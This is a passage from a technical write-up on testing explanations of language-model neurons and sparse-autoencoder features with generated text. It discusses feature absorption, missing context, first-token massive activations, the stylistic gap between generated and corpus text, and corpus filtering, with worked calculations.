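Some evidence suggests that a generator's success depends on the feature. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a model that writes text directly from a feature's direction, without examples or an explanation. The model failed to activate 11% of 512 features from an SAE with 131,000 features, and it did worse on features that were rare in the corpus.

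Ordinary rewording can also stop a feature from firing. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts on which a feature fired and checked whether it still fired. They mainly used TopK SAEs, which score every feature and keep only the *k* highest. In these, a feature can stop firing because other features now score higher, even if its own score has hardly changed. One feature ranked 128th, the last place kept, fell to 155th after a paraphrase that preserved the meaning. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, and those farthest from it 0.6% of the time.

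In these SAEs, which were trained on GPT-2, raising *k* from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, while width made a difference of less than two points. This seems to conflict with the Gemma Scope results, where SAEs with more active features had slightly higher sensitivity. The Gemma Scope SAEs give each feature its own threshold and do not rank features against each other, which may explain the difference. In either kind of SAE, a tester should check how far above the cutoff the feature's activation was on its real examples. If it was barely above, a small change of wording may be enough to stop the feature from activating, even if the new wording is natural.

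### Feature absorption

A feature can also miss relevant text because another feature fires on it instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. Their main example is a feature in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B that fires on most tokens starting with S but not on "short". A different feature, which responds only to forms of "short", fires on that token.

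The cause is the penalty that an SAE pays in training for the features it uses. Let *s* be the direction for "starts with S" and *h* the direction for the word "short", and suppose that they are perpendicular and have length one. The internal state on "short" then contains *s* + *h*, and the SAE can reproduce it in two ways:

- With two features, one for *s* and one for *h*, each with activation 1. If the penalty is the sum of the activations, it comes to 2.
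- With one feature that points along *s* + *h*. Its activation is √2, so the penalty is about 1.41.

Both options are equally accurate, so training favours the one in which fewer features fire. The "starts with S" feature must then not fire on "short", because otherwise *s* would count twice. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a small artificial model. The SAE recovered all the model's features correctly when they fired independently, but absorption appeared when one feature fired only if another did.

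The subject model still has the information in such cases. When the researchers switched off the "short" feature, Gemma-2-2B became much worse at naming the first letter of "short". When they removed the "starts with S" component from that feature before switching it off, there was no longer a significant effect.

A blind rating can't detect absorption. All fifteen excerpts come from text on which the feature fired, so none will show it firing on "short". The generator, given a list of words starting with S, may well write "short". A rater will rightly accept it, but the feature won't fire, and it wouldn't fire if a person had written the sentence either.

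Absorption could also contribute to the drop in sensitivity with width. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features, and Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in the same kinds of SAEs. But absorption is probably not the whole cause, because one of the seven SAE types, the Matryoshka SAE, lost sensitivity with width like the rest. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) reports that this type reduces the form of absorption in which a feature switches off completely.

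Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, measured absorption in 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. In TopK SAEs with 65,000 features and 20 to 40 active at a time, absorption affected 22% to 32% of the tokens whose first letter could be read from the internal state, compared with at most 2.4% in TopK SAEs with at least 160 active features. Across all the SAEs, absorption accounted for only 19% of the tokens missed by the feature matched to their first letter. Some of the other missed tokens were Indonesian verbs, whose first letter the subject model itself represents only weakly.

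To check for absorption, a tester can list the other features that fire on the token where the first one did not. If one of them is much more common on text about the concept than elsewhere, it may be firing in place of the first. In TopK SAEs, Zhang and colleagues found that a simple count of this kind had a correlation of 0.975 with the more elaborate measure across SAEs. The other feature need not be a special case of the first. In one SAE, a feature for the letters "st" accounted for 306 of the 682 S-words that the main feature missed, although it also fired on words like "estanding", which do not start with S.

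### Running a blind rating

A tester who wants to repeat the rating should use four kinds of text:

- real activating examples that the generator has not seen
- generated texts on which the feature fired
- generated texts on which it did not fire
- texts generated for a different feature

Tian and colleagues left out the second kind. If raters judge the failed texts to be less similar to the examples than the successful texts are, the failed texts have a visible fault. If raters find both equally similar, a visible fault is unlikely to be why the neuron didn't activate, although a subtle one remains possible.

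All the texts should be displayed in the same format. Real excerpts often start in the middle of a sentence and generated ones usually don't, which would reveal which texts are real. For display, the tester can cut both to the same window around the target word and mark that word, but the activations should come from the full texts.

It helps to ask raters separately whether the text fits the pattern in the examples and whether it seems to come from the same kind of source. A stilted sentence about Thursday might fit the pattern but seem to come from a different source, and a single scale from "unrelated" to "indistinguishable" would combine those two judgments. At least two people from outside the project who often use language models for writing should rate each text. The tester can then report how often the raters agreed.

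The number of texts needed depends on the smallest difference that matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 83% to 73%, a tester needs about 265 texts in each group. Taking only one text per feature keeps a few odd features from dominating the result.

The tester should exclude every text the raters reject when calculating sensitivity, whether or not the feature fired on it. Suppose a feature fires on four of ten texts, and the raters reject two of the six on which it didn't fire. Removing only those two raises its sensitivity from 0.40 to 0.50. If the raters also reject one of the four texts on which it fired, the correct figure is three out of seven, or 0.43.

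## Checking whether the text is too short or lacks context

Raters who compare a generated sentence with an excerpt of about twenty tokens can't see the rest of the document the excerpt came from. A neuron can activate on "Thursday" far into a newspaper article but not on the same word in a sentence on its own.

### How earlier text changes an activation

A language model starts with a vector for each token that contains nothing about the surrounding words. Each layer then adds to this vector in two steps, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out for the Llama family of models. The attention step brings in information from other tokens. For token number *t*, it computes

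*o*ₜ = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₜ*v*ₜ,

where each *v* is a vector computed from one token, and the weights *a*, which are different for each *t*, add up to 1. (Real models compute many such sums in parallel.) The sum stops at *t*, so later tokens contribute nothing. The feed-forward step, which contains the neurons, then processes each token's vector separately. After one layer, the vector for "on" already contains something from the words before it, so in the next layer "Thursday" can pick up information from further back through "on".

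An SAE feature fires when the model's activation vector points far enough along the feature's direction. For example, if "Thursday" contributes 2 to a feature's score, a preceding "on" contributes 3, and the threshold is 4, the feature fires for "on Thursday", which scores 5, but not for "Thursday" alone.

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-2B nearly every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, preceded only by a start-of-text token (a marker that many models expect at the beginning of an input). One feature in layer 18 stayed at zero on all 255,994 tokens. When they put "Despite" between the marker and each token, the feature fired on 39 of them, most strongly on "soundness" and "flawless". Testing "flawless" alone would have wrongly suggested that the feature doesn't respond to it.

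Short text can also favour the wrong explanation. Another layer-18 feature fired on 22 tokens after the bare marker, including the Italian "nei" and "nella". The explanation "Italian prepositional articles" then got a perfect score in a generated-text test. But English "the" dominates the feature's 45 stored corpus examples, and none of them contains any of those 22 tokens, so the explanation describes something the feature does, but apparently not what it mostly does in ordinary text.

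Many features need very little context. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that 76% of the features in one layer of a GPT-2 SAE can each be activated by a single token, while the other 24% behave in more interesting, semantic ways. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), between 30% and 78% of the top-ranked candidate features, depending on the model and data, got more than half of their total activation from just 30 tokens. But a tester can't assume that a given feature needs little context, because *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a mixture of short-lived and long-lasting features in Pythia-160M.

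A sentence on its own cannot test a few features, because the subject they track depends on the document. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, describe a pair in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B that seems to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. They amplified these features and had a language model match the output to activating examples. The model rated 4% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same document, and 71% when they came from other documents.

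### The first tokens of a text

The first token has nothing before it, so it attends only to itself, with a weight of 1. Attention's output at that position therefore depends only on the token. In the Llama and Qwen models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues studied, this output moves the token's vector toward a direction that early feed-forward steps amplify. A few entries of the vector become orders of magnitude larger than normal and stay that way until near the last layer. These "massive activations" appeared for over 98% of the vocabulary in first position, but rarely for the same tokens later in a text.

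The damage comes from rescaling. Before each step, the model rescales every vector to a standard length:

RMSNorm(*h*) = √*d* · *h* / ‖*h*‖,

where *d* is the number of entries. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries of about 1, which gives it a length of 64. If one entry grows to 1,000, the length becomes about 1,002, and rescaling shrinks all the other entries to about a sixteenth of what they would have been. The rescaled vectors of different first words end up pointing in almost the same direction.

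A neuron's input is this rescaled vector, so in the affected layers the neuron's activation on the first word should be nearly the same whether that word is "Thursday" or "watermelon". If this holds for GPT-2 XL and "Thursday" was the first word of the sentence about grocery shopping, the weekday neuron's failure to activate there is almost no evidence about whether it responds to weekdays.

SAE features have a different problem on tokens with massive activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports on TopK SAEs that allow 64 active features per token. On these tokens in three models, including GPT-2, about 63 of the 64 features help reproduce the oversized part of the vector, leaving about one to represent anything else about the token.

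When the tokenizer adds a start-of-text token, that token can take on the extreme state in place of the first word. Omitting the start-of-text token affects models differently. The table shows the same paper's measurements on inputs of up to 128 tokens. Each figure is the share of the variance in a middle layer's vectors that lies along a single direction. A very high share suggests massive activations.

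| Model | Start-of-text token | All tokens | Without first position and special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | none | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | none | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | added | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | omitted | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | added | 76.5% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | omitted | 8.8% | 8.7% |

In GPT-2, the extreme states occur at the first position, which holds an ordinary word. In Llama, the start token confines them to a position that testers don't need to score. Without the start token, the share stays at 91% even after the first position is removed, so some later tokens must have taken on extreme states too.

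*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, has massive activations with the start token and none without it. Leaving the token out still isn't safe, because Gemma then predicts text less well. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) likewise reports that a model trained with the token performs much worse when run without it.

The first token in a text can draw an outsized share of attention even when it isn't the start token. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports that when the start token was moved to the sixteenth position, both it and whichever token now came first did so. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) describes the same effect at the first position in models that have no start token.

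The start token can also produce false positives. Some features in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) activate on it orders of magnitude more strongly than on normal text. A tester who takes the highest activation anywhere in the input would count such a feature as firing on every sentence. If the corpus maximum also came from the start token, every sentence would instead fail a test that requires half of that maximum.

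Some SAEs can't represent these states. The developers of Qwen Scope, a public SAE collection, removed extreme states from the training data. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested a layer-7 SAE from this collection on all tokens, and the reconstruction error was slightly larger than the total variance. Excluding the most extreme 0.8% of tokens reduced the error to 24% of the variance. One token in a 128-token passage is 0.8%, so the excluded tokens were probably the first in their passages. A feature's activation on the first word means very little in such an SAE.

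### Real examples that fail when shortened

Tian and colleagues encountered the length problem before they generated any text. Many features no longer fired on their own activating examples when the examples included only ten tokens on each side of the firing token. The researchers therefore kept a feature only if at least 90% of its shortened examples still activated it, which allows one failure in fifteen examples.

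They applied this filter to 112 SAEs from the SAEBench collection. It excluded 35.6% of the features, and average sensitivity on generated text rose from 0.830 to 0.983. From these figures, the average for the excluded features must have been about

(0.830 − 0.644 × 0.983) / 0.356 ≈ 0.55.

More than nine in ten of the generated texts that failed therefore belonged to features that also failed on shortened real text. (This is approximate, because the published figures are averages over SAEs.)

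The filter also removed most of the difference between types of SAE. Among the widest SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, average sensitivity ranged from 0.776 for Matryoshka SAEs to 0.893 for the best type. After filtering, every type averaged between 0.978 and 0.986. Ranking these types by their unfiltered scores would therefore mostly reflect how many of their features still activate on short text.

This suggests that short text is a problem even when it is real. It may affect a generated-text test in two ways. The generator reads excerpts that have lost the relevant context, so it cannot infer what context to supply, and it then writes texts of similar length, which are too short to include that context.

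But the filter doesn't prove that missing context caused the failures. As the researchers acknowledge, it may favour simpler features. A feature that fires on "watermelon" wherever it appears will pass, and will also fire on nearly anything a generator writes about watermelons. Features that barely reach their threshold are also likely to fail both tests. Removing them raises the average even if length didn't cause their failures.

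Adding words to a text can also switch features off. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, put nouns into the sentence "This is a …" and then added one to five suitable adjectives, changing "shovel" to "yellow shovel", for example. Typically 20% to 60% of the features active on the noun stopped firing on it, and more stopped as the number of adjectives grew. Many of the lost features had also been detectable in earlier layers, and about 80% of those had fallen to near zero rather than to a strongly negative score, which suggests that they lost support rather than being actively suppressed. All the test sentences were very short, though, and features may be more stable in a full document.

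Length also doesn't explain many of the failures. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, the filter excluded 51% of features at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of one million. Among the features that remained, average sensitivity was still lower in the widest SAEs. These features fire reliably when ten real tokens precede the target, so their failures on generated text need another explanation, such as the target's position or the wording.

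A direct test would retest the excluded features with longer passages for both the generator and the subject model. If sensitivity rose, missing context would be the likely cause of the earlier low sensitivity. Tian and colleagues suggest trying longer excerpts in future work.

### Target words that come too early

Generated texts often have even less context than the shortened examples. The generator was told that an activation can only depend on earlier words, and was asked to mark the words that should activate the feature. Tian and colleagues counted the tokens before the first marked word in each text. Of the texts, 1.5% had none and about 30% had five or fewer.

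Most texts with short openings still activated the feature, but they failed more often than texts with longer openings. The researchers consider this a slight limitation, which is fair for the averages. The effect can be much larger for a single feature, because its ten texts may share a layout. Targets that appear early in the text may explain three of the eight zero scores among interpretable features.

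The link between early targets and failure is only a correlation. Some features respond to words that naturally come early, such as those in headings, and these features may be harder to activate for other reasons. A tester has to move the same target within otherwise similar text to find out whether its position matters.

### Restoring the context

The easiest check uses only real text. For each generated text, the tester counts the tokens before the target and cuts a real activating example so that the same number of tokens come before its target. Suppose 70% of the cut examples still activate the feature and 60% of the generated texts do. The gap to explain is then about 10 points, rather than the 40 points between the generated texts and the uncut examples, which all activate the feature. With 50 texts in each group, the 95% interval for the 10-point gap runs from about −9 to 29 points,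 so there may be no gap.

The real examples should cover the feature's whole range of activations, because the strongest ones are the most likely to persist when context is removed. Cutting the context to 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 tokens before the target shows how much the feature needs. If the firing rate levels off at 50, a sentence with eight tokens before the target is too short to be a fair test.

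Cutting an example removes its earlier content and moves the target closer to the start. To separate these effects, the tester can keep the last few words before the target and replace everything earlier with the same amount of text from an unrelated document.

| Earlier text removed | Earlier text replaced | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fires | Fires | The nearby words are enough |
| Silent | Fires | The target was too close to the start |
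| Silent | Silent | The feature needs the original text, or was barely above its threshold |
| Fires | Silent | The replacement text interferes |

Next, the tester adds each generated sentence to a real passage from the corpus, cut off at the end of a sentence. "Thursday is usually reserved for grocery shopping" might follow a paragraph from a local newspaper, which would move "Thursday" from the first position to perhaps the eightieth. If the neuron now fires, the explanation didn't cause the original failure. If it still doesn't fire after several such passages, the lack of preceding text is an unlikely cause, unless the neuron needs a particular kind of passage.

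The real passage can activate the feature by itself, especially if it came from the text before an activating example. The tester should therefore score only the tokens of the generated sentence, and try an unrelated sentence after the same passage. If the feature fires equally on both sentences, it is responding to the passage. The tester should also place each generated sentence after several different passages, since even one adjective can switch a feature off. The whole input should be no longer than the text sequences used to train the SAE.

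Because each sentence appears both alone and in a document, the tester can compare the results in pairs. Suppose that out of 100 sentences, 20 activate the feature only in a document and 5 only when alone. If context made no difference, the two outcomes would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven in favour of the documents would occur about 0.2% of the time. The calculation is valid only if each sentence has a different passage, because sentences that share a passage are not independent.

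To test position separately, the tester can put openings of 2, 5, 10 and 20 tokens in front of the same sentence. The tester needs several openings of each length, because the words in an opening may affect the activation as well as its length. For the weekday neuron, no opening should end in "on", because that word would probably activate the neuron regardless of the target's position.

Finally, the tester should record whether the inputs had a start-of-text token during the SAE's training, the collection of activating examples and the test. The setting should be the same in all three, and the start token should never count toward the score. For models without a start token, such as GPT-2, the tester should put texts whose target is the first token in a separate group, since a failure there may not mean the explanation is wrong.

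## How generated text differs in style from the text models are trained on

Putting a real passage before a generated sentence gives it context, but the sentence may still be unlike anything in the training corpus. Testers usually ask for tidy prose and generators produce it, but much of the text on which neurons normally fire is untidy or isn't prose.

### What testers ask for

*SAEExplainer* asks for ten test sentences of "15-30 words each" in "natural, grammatically correct English". *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) asks for "a full, grammatically correct English sentence" that exemplifies "all the key terms and structures" in the description.

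Training corpora also contain code, headings, lists, half-sentences, forum posts and spelling mistakes. Tian and colleagues show real examples for a feature that fires on the word "resource". One is a line of C++, another is a forum question about JavaScript folders, and a third is a fragment that begins "side-effect: since the check isn't so resource intensive". A generator following either prompt above would not produce text like the first or the third.

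The mismatch should be worst for features that respond to code. Explanations in *SAEExplainer* include LaTeX package declarations and the parameter types of Java servlets. A LaTeX declaration in a corpus sits near the top of a file among similar lines, but a grammatical English sentence can only mention one. Code features can still fire on English sentences, though. The feature for the Dart programming language reached 135.5 on a sentence about Dart code, above its highest stored activation on Neuronpedia, which was 80.6.

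That sentence squeezed five or six Dart terms into about twenty words, which is typical of text written to pass a test. In ordinary text, people often mention a concept in passing, as when an email mentions a Thursday appointment. A generator has to make every sentence match the description unambiguously, so it names the concept outright, often more than once. For a feature that responds to film titles containing "Hates", the generator wrote a sentence with three such titles, and the activation was four times the stored maximum. Heavy repetition can therefore make a feature look more responsive than it is to ordinary mentions. Naming the concept outright can also fail to activate a feature that responds to something implied. For example, a sentence containing the word "frustration" may not activate a feature that fires when people complain.

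Generators also tend to choose the most obvious instances of a topic. In an example from *SCAR* (2024), GPT-3.5 Turbo consistently answered a question about sorting algorithms with merge sort or quicksort, while people's answers varied more and included Stooge sort, an obscure and very slow method. Ten sentences about merge sort and quicksort are a poor test of the explanation "sorting algorithms" because they don't show how the neuron responds to other methods.

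Generated sentences also resemble one another in length, tone and construction. Puri and colleagues object that generated test sets usually contain only 5 to 20 samples and often have rigid syntax. Repeated openings do the most harm because they come before the target. If eight of ten sentences start with "Every Thursday", the test mostly measures the effect of that phrase.

To get more variety, Shafran and colleagues request one sentence at a time, show the generator the earlier ones, and tell it to write something different. Tian and colleagues found that requesting all the texts at once gave more variety than separate requests did. Their generator was given real excerpts to imitate, and it wrote a line of code and a forum question for the "resource" feature. Tidy prose is therefore largely a result of the instructions, since the same kind of model can imitate messier text when it has examples.

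Even so, some repetition remained. Tian and colleagues compared pairs of texts for the same feature and measured the longest shared run of tokens ending at the activating token.

| Pair of texts | Shared run of 2 or more tokens | Shared run of 5 or more tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Two generated texts | 27.9% | 4.3% |
| Two real examples | 18.0% | 3.7% |
| One generated, one real | 20.8% | 3.1% |

The last row shows that the generator rarely copied long passages from the examples. But the generated texts shared short phrases with each other about 1.5 times as often as the real texts did, which Tian and colleagues attribute to the model's tendency to use common wording. A count of identical tokens also misses sentences with the same structure but different words.

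Repetition makes a test set smaller than it looks. If the outcomes of any two texts have a correlation of *r*, then *n* texts are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With *r* = 0.1, ten texts are worth about five, and with *r* = 0.3, fewer than three.

### Measured differences between human and model writing

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos et al., 2026) compares the opening paragraphs of New York Times articles with paragraphs that two generations of language models wrote when given each article's headline and first three words. The older models were base models, which are trained only to continue text. The newer ones, including GPT-4o, were also trained to follow instructions, as are nearly all generators in neuron tests.

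| Source | Mean sentence length in tokens | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | Fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 2023 | 22.3 | 33% | 13% |
| Base models | 18.2–19.4 | 35–39% | 10–13% |
| New York Times, 2025 | 22.2 | 32% | 12% |
| Instruction-tuned models | 25.6–29.9 | 1–4% | 2% |

The base models wrote somewhat shorter sentences than the journalists but about as many fragments. The instruction-tuned models wrote almost no short sentences or fragments. Gude and colleagues suspect instruction tuning, but the study can't separate its effect from that of the prompts, which also changed between the two generations. The base models continued the text, whereas the newer ones were told to write "one paragraph of several sentences" as a professional journalist. Which cause is responsible hardly matters for neuron tests, which normally combine an instruction-tuned model with an instruction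 of this kind.

The newer models also used fewer names, dates and quantities than the journalists, and more adjectives and trailing phrases such as "killing all on board". Reinhart and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had models continue human texts for 500 words. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses (like the one quoted above) two to five times as often as people did, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "implementation", 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" and "palpable" at more than 100 times the human rate. Llama base models were again closer to human writing.

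The style appears even when a person has supplied the content. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models making only minimal edits to essays raised the number of adjectives by 40% to 87% and cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. When people revised their own essays, the share of any part of speech typically changed by less than 5%. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that model paraphrases of scientific text had more commas, fewer brackets and fewer common function words than the originals. A tester therefore can't get natural text just by giving the generator a real passage to reword.

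Findings on variety are less consistent. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counted the phrase "one of the most" 2,787 times in a model-written corpus and 870 times in a human-written one, and concluded that people vary their phrases more. Gude and colleagues also found a narrower range of words and constructions in the newer models. But *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025), which compared four ChatGPT models with 240 human writers, found that ChatGPT-4.5 had a more diverse vocabulary than the older models, though it was one of the two models least like the human writers. A neuron test depends more on variety between texts, which a richer vocabulary within each text does not guarantee.

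Most of these figures come from GPT-4o and models of similar age writing whole paragraphs or essays. *SAEExplainer* already used a newer generator, GPT-5.4 mini, and a single sentence has less room for mannerisms. The direction of the differences is a useful warning, but their sizes may differ in tests of neuron explanations.

### Whether style changes activations

Style can change how often a feature's trigger words appear and how strongly the feature responds to them. Only the second effect can explain why a neuron does not activate on a generated sentence that plainly contains its trigger.

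Most of the available evidence concerns how often triggers appear. Dugan and colleagues compared human peer reviews with paired reviews written by models, using a version of Gemma-2-2B that they had trained to detect machine-written text. A feature for the word "thorough" fired in 79,708 reviews by a Llama model and 9,606 human ones, while a feature for "seem" or "seems" fired in 1,133 model-written reviews and 59,993 human ones. A classifier using unmodified Gemma Scope features also separated the two kinds of review almost perfectly. These results don't show that the "seem" feature works badly on generated text, because it may fire on every "seem" that a model writes, and models may not write the word very often.

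Some features may respond to the style of generated text. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe a feature in layer 16 of Gemma-2-2B that Neuronpedia explains as keywords about diabetes. They found that its strong activations coincide with assertive claims, and that it helps identify machine-written text on many subjects. A generator asked for sentences about diabetes will probably write confident statements of fact, and these might activate the feature even if it does not respond to diabetes. The explanation would then pass the test because of the sentences' style, not their topic. Kuznetsov and colleagues did not test this possibility.

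Dugan and colleagues come closer to holding the content constant. They had Gemini rewrite documents to remove the property that one feature responds to and leave the rest unchanged. With unmodified Gemma Scope features, rewriting peer reviews shifted the targeted feature's activation by 0.55 on their normalised scale and other features' activations by 0.12. For documents on mixed subjects, the shifts were 0.31 and 0.17. So a model's rewording can change the activations of features that it was supposed to leave alone. But the rewrites may also have removed words that those features respond to, and some of the original documents were machine-written too.

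Shafran and colleagues' results offer another hint. They derived features from 200 sentences by GPT-4o mini and tested them on generated sentences, where these features did about as well as features from public SAEs trained on large corpora, or better. A style shared by the two sets of sentences could have given their features an advantage. The shared style can't have been enough by itself, because SAEs that the researchers trained on the same 200 sentences did worse, although 200 sentences is very little data for an SAE.

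This evidence is all indirect, because none of these studies compares one neuron's activations for one concept across human-written and model-written sentences with the same content.

The effect should differ between features because an SAE feature's score depends on the internal state only along a single direction **w**. If unusual style moves the state by **d**, the score changes by **w** · **d**, which is zero when **d** is perpendicular to **w**, however strange the sentence is. The feature from the earlier example scores 5 on "on Thursday" and has a threshold of 4, so it would still fire after a change of −0.5 but not after a change of −1.5.

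### Measuring the distance from the corpus

Real texts differ from each other, so a tester who measures how far generated texts are from real ones needs a baseline. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) divides the average difference between model and human passages by the standard error of the differences between two consecutive human passages. A tester can likewise compare the generated texts with one set of real texts, then compare that set with another real set as the baseline. The real texts should fit the explanation, since otherwise the subject matter will account for most of the difference. They should also match the generated texts in length and position of the target.

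The cheapest measurement is the subject model's average surprise per token. For a text of *T* tokens it is

−(1/*T*) Σ log₂ *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. If three tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their surprise is 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the average is 2. Generated text can differ from the corpus by being too predictable as well as by being too strange, so the tester should look at differences in both directions.

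The average predictability of a whole text is a poor guide to whether it activates a particular neuron. The weekday neuron may activate on "on Thursday" in a badly spelled, very surprising diary entry, but not on a bland, highly predictable sentence that starts with "Thursday", because "on" is missing. Equal averages also don't show that two sets of text have the same style. Binoculars, a detector that relies on token probabilities, had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.89 on the four general test sets that Dugan and colleagues used, well below their classifier on unmodified SAE features. Their classifier had the advantage of training on related data, but it evidently used differences that Binoculars missed.

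Training a classifier to tell generated texts from real ones can reveal such differences. Ten sentences are far too few to train one, so a tester would need to pool texts written for many explanations and measure accuracy on explanations the classifier has not seen. Accuracy near 50% means the classifier found no difference, though a better classifier might find one.

A classifier can accurately separate generated text from human text for a trivial reason. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a feature that separated human text from ChatGPT-3.5 text with an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A difference at the end of a text can't have affected a neuron's activation on an earlier word, so the classifier should be given only the text up to and including the target word.

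The neuron can serve as a classifier too. If it fires on a share *p* of the real texts and *q* of the generated ones, the rule "real if the neuron fires" has a balanced accuracy of

½ (1 + *p* − *q*).

With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.5, this is 0.70. If the trained classifier's accuracy is only 0.55 on the same texts, it fails to detect something that the neuron responds to. An accuracy of 0.95 shows that the texts differ, but the difference may be irrelevant to the neuron. The comparison is fair only if the tester didn't select the real texts because the neuron fired on them.

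For SAE features, the tester can also compare reconstruction error on generated and natural text. This error is the squared distance ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² between the subject model's internal state **x** and the SAE's reconstruction **x̂**, divided by the variance of the states. A higher error on generated text suggests that the SAE represents that text less well, possibly because the SAE's training data contained little such text. Tokens with massive activations can dominate this error, so the tester should leave them out.

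The SAE's reconstruction error adds up mistakes in every direction, whereas a feature's score depends on only one. The SAE may lose information about tone and still represent the weekday perfectly. High error on the failed sentences may also be a result of the feature's failure to fire rather than its cause. Suppose a feature should have had an activation of 3 but had 0, and no other feature made up for it. If the feature writes to the reconstruction along a direction of length one, and the remaining error is perpendicular to that direction, the missing activation alone adds 3² = 9 to the squared error. The tester should therefore check whether the error is also high on tokens where the feature was never expected to fire.

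## Testing the same explanation on real text

Measuring the style of generated sentences shows how much they differ from the corpus, but not whether that difference kept the neuron from firing. A more direct check is to collect real passages that fit the same explanation and see whether the neuron fires on them. If it doesn't, unnatural text can't be the only reason it failed to fire on the generated sentences.

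Suppose the weekday neuron fires on 40 of 100 generated sentences. The tester searches the corpus for the seven weekday names, picks 100 matching passages at random and finds that the neuron fires on 50. About 50 of the 60 failures on generated text would then be expected even if the text were natural, which leaves about 10 that odd wording could explain. If the neuron had fired on 90 of the corpus passages, about 50 failures would need another explanation, and unnatural text would be a strong candidate.

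The tester has to choose the real passages without looking at their activations. The neuron's stored activating examples are useless for this test because the neuron fires on all of them by definition. The real passages should also have about as much text before the target as the generated ones do. Otherwise, a difference in activation could be due to a lack of context.

Even then, the two sets may contain different instances of the concept. Suppose the neuron fires on weekdays only when they follow "on". If 60% of the weekdays in the corpus follow "on" but only 20% of those in the generated text do, the firing rates will be 60% and 20%, even if the generated text is natural. A tester who suspects this can reveal it by comparing the two sets' firing rates separately for weekdays that follow "on" and weekdays that don't.

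### Filtering a corpus with a language model

A string search can find weekdays but not "discussions of neuroscience", because a passage can discuss neuroscience without using the word. For concepts like this, the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results, describes a method called dataset filtering. A language model rates many corpus passages for relevance to the concept. The tester keeps the passages with high ratings and measures how often the feature fires on them. The model only has to recognise the concept, whereas a model generating test passages has to cover all the ways the concept can occur, in realistic proportions.

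The researchers applied this to four features of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic had labelled in an earlier paper as brain sciences, transit infrastructure, popular tourist attractions and the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets, each 128 tokens long, on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers told it to consider how often the text mentioned the concept and how central the concept was. They computed the activations with each snippet inside 2,048 tokens of context, and counted a feature as firing if its activation was above zero on any token in the snippet.

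This was an easy test to pass, since the text was real, the context was long and even a weak activation counted. The search found too few snippets about the Golden Gate Bridge, but the other three features did not fire on most snippets rated 9 or 10. One snippet rated 10 for neuroscience explains that axons, the long fibres of nerve cells, do not grow through scar tissue, and names proteins that may inhibit them. The brain sciences feature did not fire on any token in it.

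Unnatural wording can't be the cause, but either the label or the feature could be. The August 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* mentions a similar case, a "flower" feature that fires on a description of one flower but not another.

Judging by some of the published snippets, the labels may have been too broad. The transit feature did not activate on a forum discussion of ring roads and tunnel-boring machines, which Claude had rated 9 for transit infrastructure. A feature that responds only to trains and buses could easily get that label and would not activate on this text. Claude was also instructed to rate how relevant the concept was to the snippet, and a snippet can be highly relevant to neuroscience without containing whatever activates the feature.

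Anthropic also counted how many of the top-rated snippets activated each of the other features. The labelled features ranked in the top 0.1% to 10%, but many others fired on more of the snippets. The most responsive feature for neuroscience seemed to fire on descriptions of experimental methods in studies of people. Another feature tended to fire very close to the word "brain", often where the brain sciences feature did not. The researchers could not interpret the most responsive feature for transit. For tourist attractions, a feature that responds to the history of such places fired on every snippet rated 9 or higher.

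The topic of neuroscience may therefore be spread over several features, each covering part of it. But a large enough group of features will cover almost anything by chance. If 50 unrelated features each fire on a random 5% of snippets, at least one of them will fire on

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

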